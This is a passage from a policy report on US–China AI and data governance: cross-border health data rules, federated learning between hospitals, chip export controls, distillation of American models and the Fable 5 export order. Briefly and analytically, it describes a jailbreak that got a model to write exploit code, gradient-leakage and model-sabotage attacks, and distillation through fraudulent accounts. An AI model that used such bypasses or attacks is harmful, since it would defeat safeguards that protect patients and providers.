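The rule covers a transfer only if it involves data brokerage (a sale, licence or similar deal) or a vendor, employment or investment agreement. It bans brokerage outright, along with any other covered agreement that would give a covered person bulk genomic or similar biological data, or samples from which a laboratory could derive them. The remaining agreements are allowed with security measures, yearly independent audits and records that the American party keeps for ten years. The law firm White & Case (2026) says the security measures are designed to prevent covered persons from accessing the data.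 An engineer in Shanghai could therefore maintain a hospital's servers but could not easily train a model on its patients' records.

The rule has broad exemptions, including ordinary banking, telephone roaming, a company's internal payroll, federally funded research, and trials that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. The department can also license transactions that the rule would otherwise forbid, and aims to answer applications within 45 days.

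The thresholds had not changed by July 2026, but the rule had become riskier to ignore. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Rule* (2026) lists a maximum civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, along with possible criminal charges. In June a federal court let a private lawsuit based on an alleged violation proceed, and the House committee on China questioned five drug companies about their trials there.

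### The Chinese rules

China's Data Security Law of 2021 sorts data into general, important and core. Data are "important" if a leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. *Balancing openness and control* (Thibaut, 2026) explains that this category is deliberately vague, which lets regulators decide case by case. Large or linked sets of health records often qualify, as do sets used to train AI.

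The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, protects individuals. It classes all medical information as sensitive and offers three routes for sending personal data abroad: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, certification by an approved body, or a standard contract with the recipient. The administration relaxed the system in March 2024 with the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*. For organisations that do not run critical infrastructure, the route now depends mostly on how many people's data they have sent abroad since 1 January of that year:

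- **None of the three** for ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people.
- **A contract or certification** for ordinary information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000.
- **A security assessment** for anything above those numbers, and for any important data.

Sending a single patient's scan abroad from China can require a contract, while the American rule applies only to scans of more than 10,000 patients. China's 2024 provisions exempt academic cooperation only if the data contain no personal information or important data. Detailed rules for the certification route came into force on 1 January 2026.

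Genomes fall under a stricter set of rules on "human genetic resources". Foreign organisations may not collect or store these in China and can study them only with a Chinese partner and official approval. The rules do not cover scans unless they contain genetic information.

In May 2026 China's National Health Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *China's HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing*, report that the threshold at which population studies need approval would rise from 3,000 people sampled to 10,000. A company would count as foreign only if foreigners held at least half its equity. Researchers could publish or present genetic data abroad without waiting for clearance if they first deposited the data at a national centre. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data* describes the deposit requirement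 as a way to expand the state's access to genetic information. The proposal would save scientists a week or two and give the state another copy of their data.

Jamestown also criticises China for keeping genomic data at home while drawing in more from overseas. That is fair, but the American rule also restricts data going out more than data coming in. For example, the Justice Department says the rule does not restrict an American company from receiving Americans' data that is already in Chinese hands. When each country controls exports and welcomes imports, neither has much reason to send its data first.

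### Two hospitals and a cancer model

Suppose a hospital in Boston and one in Shanghai want to train a model that detects lung cancer early. Boston has scans and genomes from 12,000 patients, and Shanghai has them from 8,000. The hospitals have a good medical reason to combine the data. Mutations in the EGFR gene drive about half of cases of the most common type of lung cancer in East Asian patients but only about 15 per cent in patients of European descent, so a model that learned from one group may do badly on the other.

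Under the American rule, Boston's options depend mainly on how the hospitals arrange the work:

| Arrangement | Boston sends scans only | Boston sends scans and genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint study for a journal, with no payment | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |
| Shanghai funds the study and receives the data in return | Banned | Banned |
| Boston hires the Shanghai hospital to analyse the data | Allowed with security measures | Banned |
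| A US federal grant covers the shared work | Exempt | Exempt |
| An FDA-regulated trial of the finished model | Exempt for data that are part of the trial | Exempt for data that are part of the trial |

The first row is the most surprising. In one of the department's examples, an American researcher and a colleague in a country of concern exchange bulk biological data for several months while writing a paper. The rule does not apply because neither pays the other. This is welcome for science but leaves a large gap in a security measure, since a foreign intelligence service could use a free genome as easily as one it bought. The hospitals would still need to be careful, because if Boston received a share of the income from the model, lawyers could reasonably call that payment.

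Grant-making agencies can also narrow the exemption for federal grants by adding their own limits. Since April 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has barred institutions in the six countries from its controlled-access databases. Morgan Lewis warns that the trial exemption may not cover exploratory research outside the trial's protocol.

Sending Shanghai's data to Boston takes more steps:

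1. **Consent.** Patients must agree separately to the transfer after the hospital has told them who will receive the data and why. Thibaut describes a 2024 case in which a Chinese court rejected consent that a company had folded into a long privacy policy. If the hospitals later want to study another disease, they may have to ask again.
2. **Scans.** With 8,000 patients, the Shanghai hospital can use a standard contract or certification. At 10,000 it would need a security assessment, and it may not split the data to stay below the limit. Regulators could also demand an assessment at any size if they decided that the scans were important data or that the hospital was critical infrastructure.
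3. **Genomes.** The National Health Commission must approve the joint research, and the hospital must report the transfer in advance and submit a backup copy. Under rules from 2023, sending out more than 500 sequenced genomes also triggers a security review. If the recipient or purpose changes, the National Health Commission requires a further report before the change takes effect.

Approval under one system does not guarantee approval under the other. A patient may also withdraw consent, but by then the model will have been trained on the scan, and the only sure way to remove the scan's influence is to retrain the model without it.

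The two countries' rules can also conflict. Chinese regulations give the Chinese partner in joint genetic research full access to the project's records and data, but if the hospitals had a commercial agreement, the American rule would forbid Boston to give Shanghai access to its genomes. American auditors might ask Shanghai for records, but Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval. Under Chinese regulations of April 2026 on countering foreign jurisdiction, obeying the American rule could also lead to a penalty in China. An unpaid academic study with full Chinese approval is probably the only simple way to pool all the data, but its results would be hard to turn into a product.

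### Training without moving the data

The hospitals could try to avoid these problems by leaving the records where they are. In federated learning, both hospitals start with the same model, train it on their own patients' data and send only the changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A coordinator averages the results, usually giving more weight to the hospital with more patients, and sends the new version back for another round. If training moves one parameter to 0.50 in Boston and 0.60 in Shanghai, and Boston has a weight of 0.6 and Shanghai 0.4, the average is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.54.

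In 2022 a group of researchers reported that they had used the method to train a model to outline brain tumours, with data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The model was 33 per cent better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons could remove.

But the updates can reveal patients' data. For example, a very simple model might calculate a risk score by multiplying tumour size and a blood marker level by one parameter each, then adding a constant. Training on one patient changes the constant in proportion to the model's error, and changes each parameter by that same amount multiplied by the patient's corresponding measurement. If the parameters change by 0.6 and 1.4 and the constant changes by 0.2, anyone who sees the update can divide the first two numbers by the third and recover a tumour size of 3 centimetres and a marker level of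 7.

Real models are far more complicated, and averaging over many patients hides most of the detail. Even so, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker could reconstruct training images almost exactly from model updates computed on only a few images. Genomes are also hard to hide in averages. In 2008 researchers found that they could use summary statistics alone to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a large pool, and the National Institutes of Health soon removed such statistics from public view.

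Two common defences are of limited use here. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update and reveals only the combined result. With two hospitals this achieves nothing, because Boston can subtract its own contribution from 0.54 and find Shanghai's 0.60. Secure aggregation needs at least a third participant that does not collude with either. Differential privacy adds random noise to the updates, which gives a mathematical guarantee that no single patient changes them much. But stronger protection requires more noise, which most harms what the model learns about rare cancers.

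Another approach is to send the analysts' code to the data. Programmers in Boston would write the training program, and staff in Shanghai would run it on their own computers and return only results they had checked. Britain's OpenSAFELY system lets researchers study the health service's records this way without seeing them. The results can still reveal information about individual patients. If one table shows 11 patients with a rare tumour and another shows that 10 of them are under 90, readers can infer that the other is 90 or older. A dishonest program could also hide patient records inside the trained model, and an inspector could not find them by reading its millions of parameters. The Boston programmers, for their part, would have to let the staff in Shanghai see their code.

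The law is not settled on either method. The Justice Department counts the ability to view data "in any form" as access, and ignores any security measures in deciding this. In one of its examples, an American subsidiary breaks the ban by knowingly licensing its Chinese parent a chatbot that can reproduce the health records in its training data, even though the licence covers only the chatbot. By the same reasoning, a commercial exchange of updates that leak genomes would be hard to defend. The hospitals could ask for an advisory opinion on their plan, which the department tries to provide within 30 days.

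Gu and colleagues point out that China's Cyberspace Administration treats data as exported if someone abroad can search or download them, even if they never leave a Chinese server. Remote login therefore doesn't avoid the rules. Running a foreign partner's code without giving the partner a login looks safer, and Thibaut recommends both federated learning and controlled research environments to foreign firms.

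The best plan for these two hospitals would be to train on scans at each site, add a third hospital elsewhere and leave out the genomes. Reducing each genome to a single EGFR result would not help much with the American rule, which counts the result of a genetic test as genomic data. Neither hospital could inspect the other's patients, so each should test every update on its own cases before accepting it. These tests would catch careless work but might miss sabotage, such as training the model to overlook one unusual kind of tumour.

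### Attempts at agreement

Governments have not cooperated as closely as the hospitals could. China announced a Global Initiative on Data Security in September 2020, a month after the Trump administration expanded its campaign to keep Chinese companies out of telephone networks, app stores and cloud services. Under the initiative, states would not use technology for mass surveillance of other countries, make their companies store foreign data at home, or obtain data located in another country without its permission, and suppliers would not install back doors.

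Much of this is sensible, and it would protect the digital sovereignty that Europeans and Indians wanted at the roundtables. It also suited China. A 2018 US law lets American courts order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and the initiative would have ruled out most such orders. But China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so American officials had little reason to trust a Chinese promise not to demand data held abroad. The initiative included no way to verify compliance, and Washington did not join.

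In November 2024 China released an initiative on cross-border data flows, which supported the movement of data for ordinary business and asked governments not to single out particular countries or companies. About five weeks later, the US Justice Department issued its final rule, which names six countries. China's own rules apply equally to all foreign countries, so on paper they satisfy the initiative, but their category of "important data" is vague enough that a regulator can discriminate without saying so.

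The EU and China made a more modest attempt in August 2024, when the European Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a mechanism for discussing data flows. European companies had complained that they could not tell which of their data China considered important. The mechanism covers non-personal data from businesses such as carmakers, insurers and drug companies. Neither side had to change a law to take part, and European officials gained a regular way to raise particular cases. It is a useful model because a clear list of important data would help foreign companies without weakening China's control over anything on the list.

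The mechanism does not cover personal data, and the dispute over them has continued. Thibaut cites a 2025 report that major European research funders had paused some work with China because of its data laws. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data were adequately protected there. TikTok appealed. American and Chinese policy documents on AI overlap little on privacy, so a similar mechanism between Washington and Beijing would also do better to start with industrial data.

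### The TikTok settlement

TikTok was a test of whether a country can keep a popular service while removing its foreign owner's control. Its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, and American officials feared that Beijing could make the company hand over users' data or manipulate what users saw. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying mainly on the danger to users' data. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while the two governments negotiated.

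The TikTok settlement closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture took over American users' data, content moderation and the algorithm that recommends videos. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent at which the law would treat the venture as Chinese-controlled. Oracle stores the data in its American cloud. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. ByteDance kept the advertising and online shopping businesses.

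Each government gave something up. The United States accepted a Chinese shareholder and a Chinese algorithm, although the 2024 law forbids cooperation with the former owner on running a recommendation algorithm. China allowed the licence even though it had added such algorithms to its export-control list in 2020. The arrangement separates data storage from ownership fairly well, since Oracle can monitor where the data go, but it limits the former owner's influence less well. Engineers who retrain a recommendation system and inspect its code may still miss biases carried over from the original, and the advertising business still needs some information about what American users do.

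The settlement would be difficult to repeat. It came more than five years after Trump first tried to force a sale, and it required an act of Congress and the attention of two presidents for a single app. It is also hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's rule, which treats a Chinese investment as passive only if it is below 10 per cent and brings no seat on the board. ByteDance's stake is nearly twice that limit, and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, is a director of the venture. An ordinary company with bulk American data and a similar Chinese investor would have to meet the security requirements, unless an exemption applied.

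### Individuals first, governments second

Under the Indian participants' idea of two-tier ownership, data would belong first to individuals and second to their governments. That single principle would replace this kind of bargaining. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler compare the individual tier to the EU's privacy law. The proposal is attractive to countries like India, whose citizens' data mostly enrich companies elsewhere. It would give an Indian patient a claim against a foreign hospital or app, and the Indian government's lawyers could press that claim.

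Secondary ownership is the problem with this principle. If a Chinese student had a scan at the Boston hospital, Beijing would have a claim to it, which is the kind of access the American rule is meant to prevent. If she were a Uyghur exile or a critic of the Communist Party, the claim could endanger her family. A person with two nationalities would have two secondary owners, who might be rivals. The proposal does not explain what happens when a person and her government disagree, and a government that can imprison its citizens can usually pressure them into consenting.

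Ownership is also a poor fit for data. An owner can normally sell what she owns, but the American rule forbids some sales even when the people concerned agree, because the harm falls on others as well. A person's genome, for example, also reveals information about parents and children who never gave permission. A court can order the return of a file, as it could a car, but it cannot know how many copies remain.

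India's 2023 data protection law gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data but does not make them its owners. It also lets the government exempt its own agencies and forbid transfers to countries it names, which is closer to the American approach than to the roundtable's idea.

The first half of the proposal is worth keeping as a set of rights that follow the person across borders. The second half would be safer as a government's duty to help its citizens. A government could bring a case abroad at a citizen's request, without gaining any right to see the data. The United States and China could each accept this without changing their export rules, though China would first have to let its citizens refuse the help.

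## Chip controls and copied models

A government can't recall chips or data once they have been exported. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China, and it now accuses Chinese companies of making up for the shortage by copying American models. The Chinese government sees both the controls and the accusation as attempts to hold China back.

### Why chips matter

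Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. One Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, would take about 190 years at full speed, and 10,000 would take a week. The chips exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them also affects training time.

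Running a trained model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. One answer needs little computing power, but a company serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents needs many chips. A chip shortage therefore limits how many people can use a model, how many experiments its developers can run, and how large the next model can be.

### The American controls

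In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. BIS said it aimed to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". The rules also cover foreign goods made with American technology, so they apply to chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

The first rule restricted a chip only if it was fast and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling. A year later BIS replaced the link test with performance density, which compares a chip's computing power with its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that licence requirements spread to 43 countries to stop middlemen from passing chips on. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions,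 and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration never enforced the rule. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December approved sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's best.

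Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 sales to China. China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers bought, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test them, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Chips passing through the United States for testing incurred a 25 per cent tariff.

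### The H200s that China did not want

Chinese companies ordered the H200 in large numbers, but most of the chips never reached the mainland. The table draws on Financial Express; Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026); Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*; Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026); and James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

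| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **January** | Beijing allows ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them |
| **March** | Nvidia has orders and American licences, and restarts production |
| **May** | Washington has licensed ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but they hold back after guidance from Beijing |
| **July** | A US official tells Congress that very few H200s have reached China or Hong Kong |
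| **August** | ByteDance and Tencent receive their first chips, with Beijing approving each purchase |
| **November** | About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia stops shipping |

Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders", The Straits Times reports. But Nvidia's accounts show $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200 and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 chips, far fewer than the Hong Kong figure of 600,000. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the 600,000 as sales or the estimate is too high. In either case, the main obstacle was the need for Beijing's permission.

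Nvidia did not explain why it stopped. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as its chief executive the week before.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the analyst Dylan Patel says that Malaysia added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He says much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese firms. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer.

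On 16 November 2026, BIS reversed that position. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such a company. Operators already serving one have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, but American companies that file monthly reports are exempt, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

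The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A cluster at the threshold could do the same work in about five months. The rule therefore allows enough computing power to train a good 2024 model, but not a large frontier model.

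It also leaves a gap, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group. A company renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites would stay below it everywhere. Those 7,000 chips would be poor for training one large model but good for running smaller ones.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. The firm also sees signs of a split in the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

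### China's counter-measures

China's strongest reply lies outside computing, in its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals in response to American tariffs. That October it extended the controls to more metals and to some foreign products containing Chinese material, much as the American rules cover chips made in Taiwan. It had already banned sales to the United States of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, in December 2024, one day after Washington issued its rules.

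After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China suspended its newest rare-earth controls for a year, and Washington suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo writes that the May 2026 summit should have reaffirmed the promise to avoid major escalation but did not appear to. The suspension was due to expire in November, the month BIS restricted remote access. China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures to the remote-access rule but did not name any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

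Beijing's other response is to favour Chinese chips. It has kept foreign AI chips out of state-funded data centres, James reports, and the hold on H200s protects Huawei's market. The hold also hurts Chinese developers, who had ordered the chips.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from someone else's. A strong "teacher" model produces training material for a weaker "student":

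1. Developers write questions that cover the skills they want, such as repairing computer code.
2. They put the questions to the teacher and save its answers, with the reasoning if it is visible.
3. They discard the poor answers, often with the help of another model.
4. They train the student to reproduce the rest.
5. They test the student and return to the teacher for more on its weak subjects.

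In step 4, the student predicts each token of the teacher's answer, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.22 for a probability of 0.8. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, popularised a version in which the student learns from all the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a picture a 90 per cent chance of being a cat and a 9 per cent chance of being a lynx, the student also learns that the two look alike. An outside customer usually gets only the finished answer, and so needs more examples.

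Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can use a small number of examples. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They added translations to make 10,750 examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also doesn't copy all of the teacher's abilities, and the student still needs chips.

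Providers struggle to detect distillation because each question can look like ordinary work. Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese laboratories held over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That is about 670 exchanges per account, or seven a day if spread over three months, which is fewer than many legitimate customers have.

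The signs of copying appear only when a provider compares accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) mentions accounts that never pause, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Requests often come through resellers that hide the customer's identity and country, so a provider may see only part of the pattern. US agencies suggest that providers quietly give suspects a weaker model or less useful answers. Honest customers mistaken for copiers would then get worse service without knowing why.

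### Copying or theft

Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, but violating them is primarily a breach of contract. American copyright law gives little protection to text without a human author. Trade-secret law allows people to learn how a product works by studying it, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A company that opened thousands of accounts under false names is therefore in a weaker legal position than one that only asked the model questions.

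On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the fullest accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these firms extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development. They allege that Moonshot used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

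The advisory is more convincing about the traffic than about its effects. It lists the American models from which it says DeepSeek took data to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek had released both by January 2025. Most of the listed models came out later, so they could have helped only with updated versions. Moonshot's list includes a model that OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That may be so, but DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

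Bessent threatened to sanction firms whose distillation amounts to theft and to add them to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of double standards, since American companies distil too.

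Chinese officials had been less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

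It is still unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap between the two countries' models. The same US official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Asia Times describes two of the engineering methods. One activates only the relevant parts of a model for each question, and the other has the model attend only to the relevant parts of a text. Both save computing power, and neither requires distilling an American model. Nobody has published a comparison of the same frontier model trained with and without distilled data, which would settle the question. The Reuters documents mostly concern smaller models, so they are good evidence that distillation is widespread but not that it produced China's best systems.

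The disputes over chip controls and copied models aggravate each other. Chinese developers gain more from copying existing models' answers when they have fewer chips, and their copying makes the chip controls less effective.

### Foreigners and Fable 5

In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners in cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut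 off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. This cause had no particular connection with China. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all the models it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

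Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to address security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Most of the account of the security problem comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor. If its tests are right, the order kept little from Chinese attackers, who could download Kimi instead.

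The order was the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

### Time and leverage

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives American developers time to make AI safe and gives Washington something to bargain with. The evidence for a lead in compute is good. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of what Nvidia does, and Chinese companies train models abroad, which they would not do if they had enough chips at home. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use.

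But time helps safety only if developers use it for safety, and no rule requires them to. The Commerce Department controls what Nvidia may sell to China but does not ask any American laboratory to slow down or test more. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, it did so voluntarily.

The argument that controls provide leverage has mixed support. At Busan, each side suspended some controls in return for relief from the other's, so controls can be traded for concessions. In the H200 decision, however, Washington relaxed a control in return for a 25 per cent tariff and conditions on the sale, and asked for no commitment on AI safety.

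### Safety or containment

Critics reply that the controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Chen Xia, a Shandong columnist quoted in Asia Times, expected the autumn talks to produce only "toothless" clauses because Washington would not give way on technology. A columnist's opinion is weak evidence of what leaders think. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society gives better evidence in DigiChina, where she writes that Chinese officials at first treated Anthropic's Mythos as hype or a pretext for restrictions. They then grew worried that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Suspicion had delayed their interest in safety, but they became interested once they saw a concrete danger, and the agreement on an incident channel followed while the chip controls were still in force.

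Critics also say that the controls speed up China's chip industry. Beijing was already supporting the industry eight years before the first broad controls. It has put nearly $100 billion into a semiconductor fund since 2014, according to Tobin in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. The controls added customers, because companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to buy from Huawei. Estimates of how far behind Chinese chips are vary widely. Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind" when he wanted permission to sell there, while Bessent says "many years" when he defends the restrictions.

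Both sides of this argument can be right at different times. Suppose China makes 100 units of compute a year and could import another 200. With imports, its own output grows by 50 per cent a year. Without them it grows by 80 per cent, because every customer buys at home:

| Year | Supply with imports | Supply without imports |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 350 | 180 |
| **2** | 425 | 324 |
| **3** | 538 | 583 |
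| **4** | 706 | 1,050 |

On these invented figures, the controls reduce China's supply for two years and increase it from the third. If home output grew by 60 per cent instead of 80, the increase would start in the fifth year. A government that wants to give up the controls in exchange for something should therefore do so early, while they still reduce China's supply.

### What could be traded

H200 licences have lost much of their value as a bargaining offer, since Beijing would not let most of the chips in. Chinese developers would want better chips, better chipmaking machines, computing power abroad or lawful access to American models. Washington is more reluctant to offer these because they are worth more.

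Limits on copying look the most negotiable. After Chengdu, a narrow agreement could leave distillation legal but ban false identities and account resale. In return, American companies could sell the right to distil their older models. Anthropic's terms allow distillation with permission. Beijing might accept because its developers want to know what is allowed and would keep a lawful source of training data. It might refuse because accepting the ban would look like a confession and would end a cheap way to copy the newest models. Washington would have to reward companies it has just accused of theft. It would also struggle to judge compliance, since fewer suspicious accounts could mean either less copying or better disguises.

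Both countries would benefit more from stronger security than either admits, because criminals who stole a dangerous model could attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. Washington could license chip sales to Chinese developers who guard their models against theft and test them for dangerous abilities before release. But guarding a model achieves little if it is open-weight, as many Chinese models are. Security would then depend mostly on testing before publication, and Beijing would not let Americans decide which models pass. It could more easily accept a standard that also applied to American laboratories, because it doubts that Washington regulates them well.

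Inspection is the hardest measure to get accepted, at least in China. Engadget reports that Chinese officials already worry that H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities because the chips pass through the United States. Extra monitoring would make them more suspicious. Rented chips in a third country are a better place to start. BIS will consider licences for large rentals case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). For example, BIS could let a Chinese company rent 5,000 chips in Singapore if the operator reported the size and length of each job. Washington could end the arrangement if the company cheated, which it can't do with chips in Shenzhen. Beijing would dislike that power, particularly after June, but a guaranteed notice period would make it easier to accept.

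Any such deal also depends on whether Beijing believes the relief will last. If the relief is worth 10 to China and it must give up something worth 6, it gains only if it thinks Washington is more than 60 per cent likely to keep its word. Chinese buyers saw Washington stop sales of the H20 chip and then allow them again three months later, so they may well put the likelihood lower. Exchanging concessions in small stages would reduce the problem, for example a few months of licensed computing for a few months of action against fake accounts. The Busan truce worked in roughly this way, but each government could tell from the other's shipments whether it was holding. Only the American companies would see the evidence on fake accounts, and they would have to show Beijing enough of it to be convincing without revealing to the copiers how they were caught.

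## Joint safety research and verified limits on AI development

Any deal over chips or copied models would require one side to trust evidence that the other holds. Methods for checking that evidence are among the few things American and Chinese AI researchers could develop together fairly safely. Without such methods, neither government could trust the other to keep to a limit on training frontier models, the most ambitious commitment anyone has proposed.

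### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four ways in which joint research could go wrong. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It might help the rival more than the home country. It might expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the defences of a power grid. Or it might let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They graded each risk for four areas of research:

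| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
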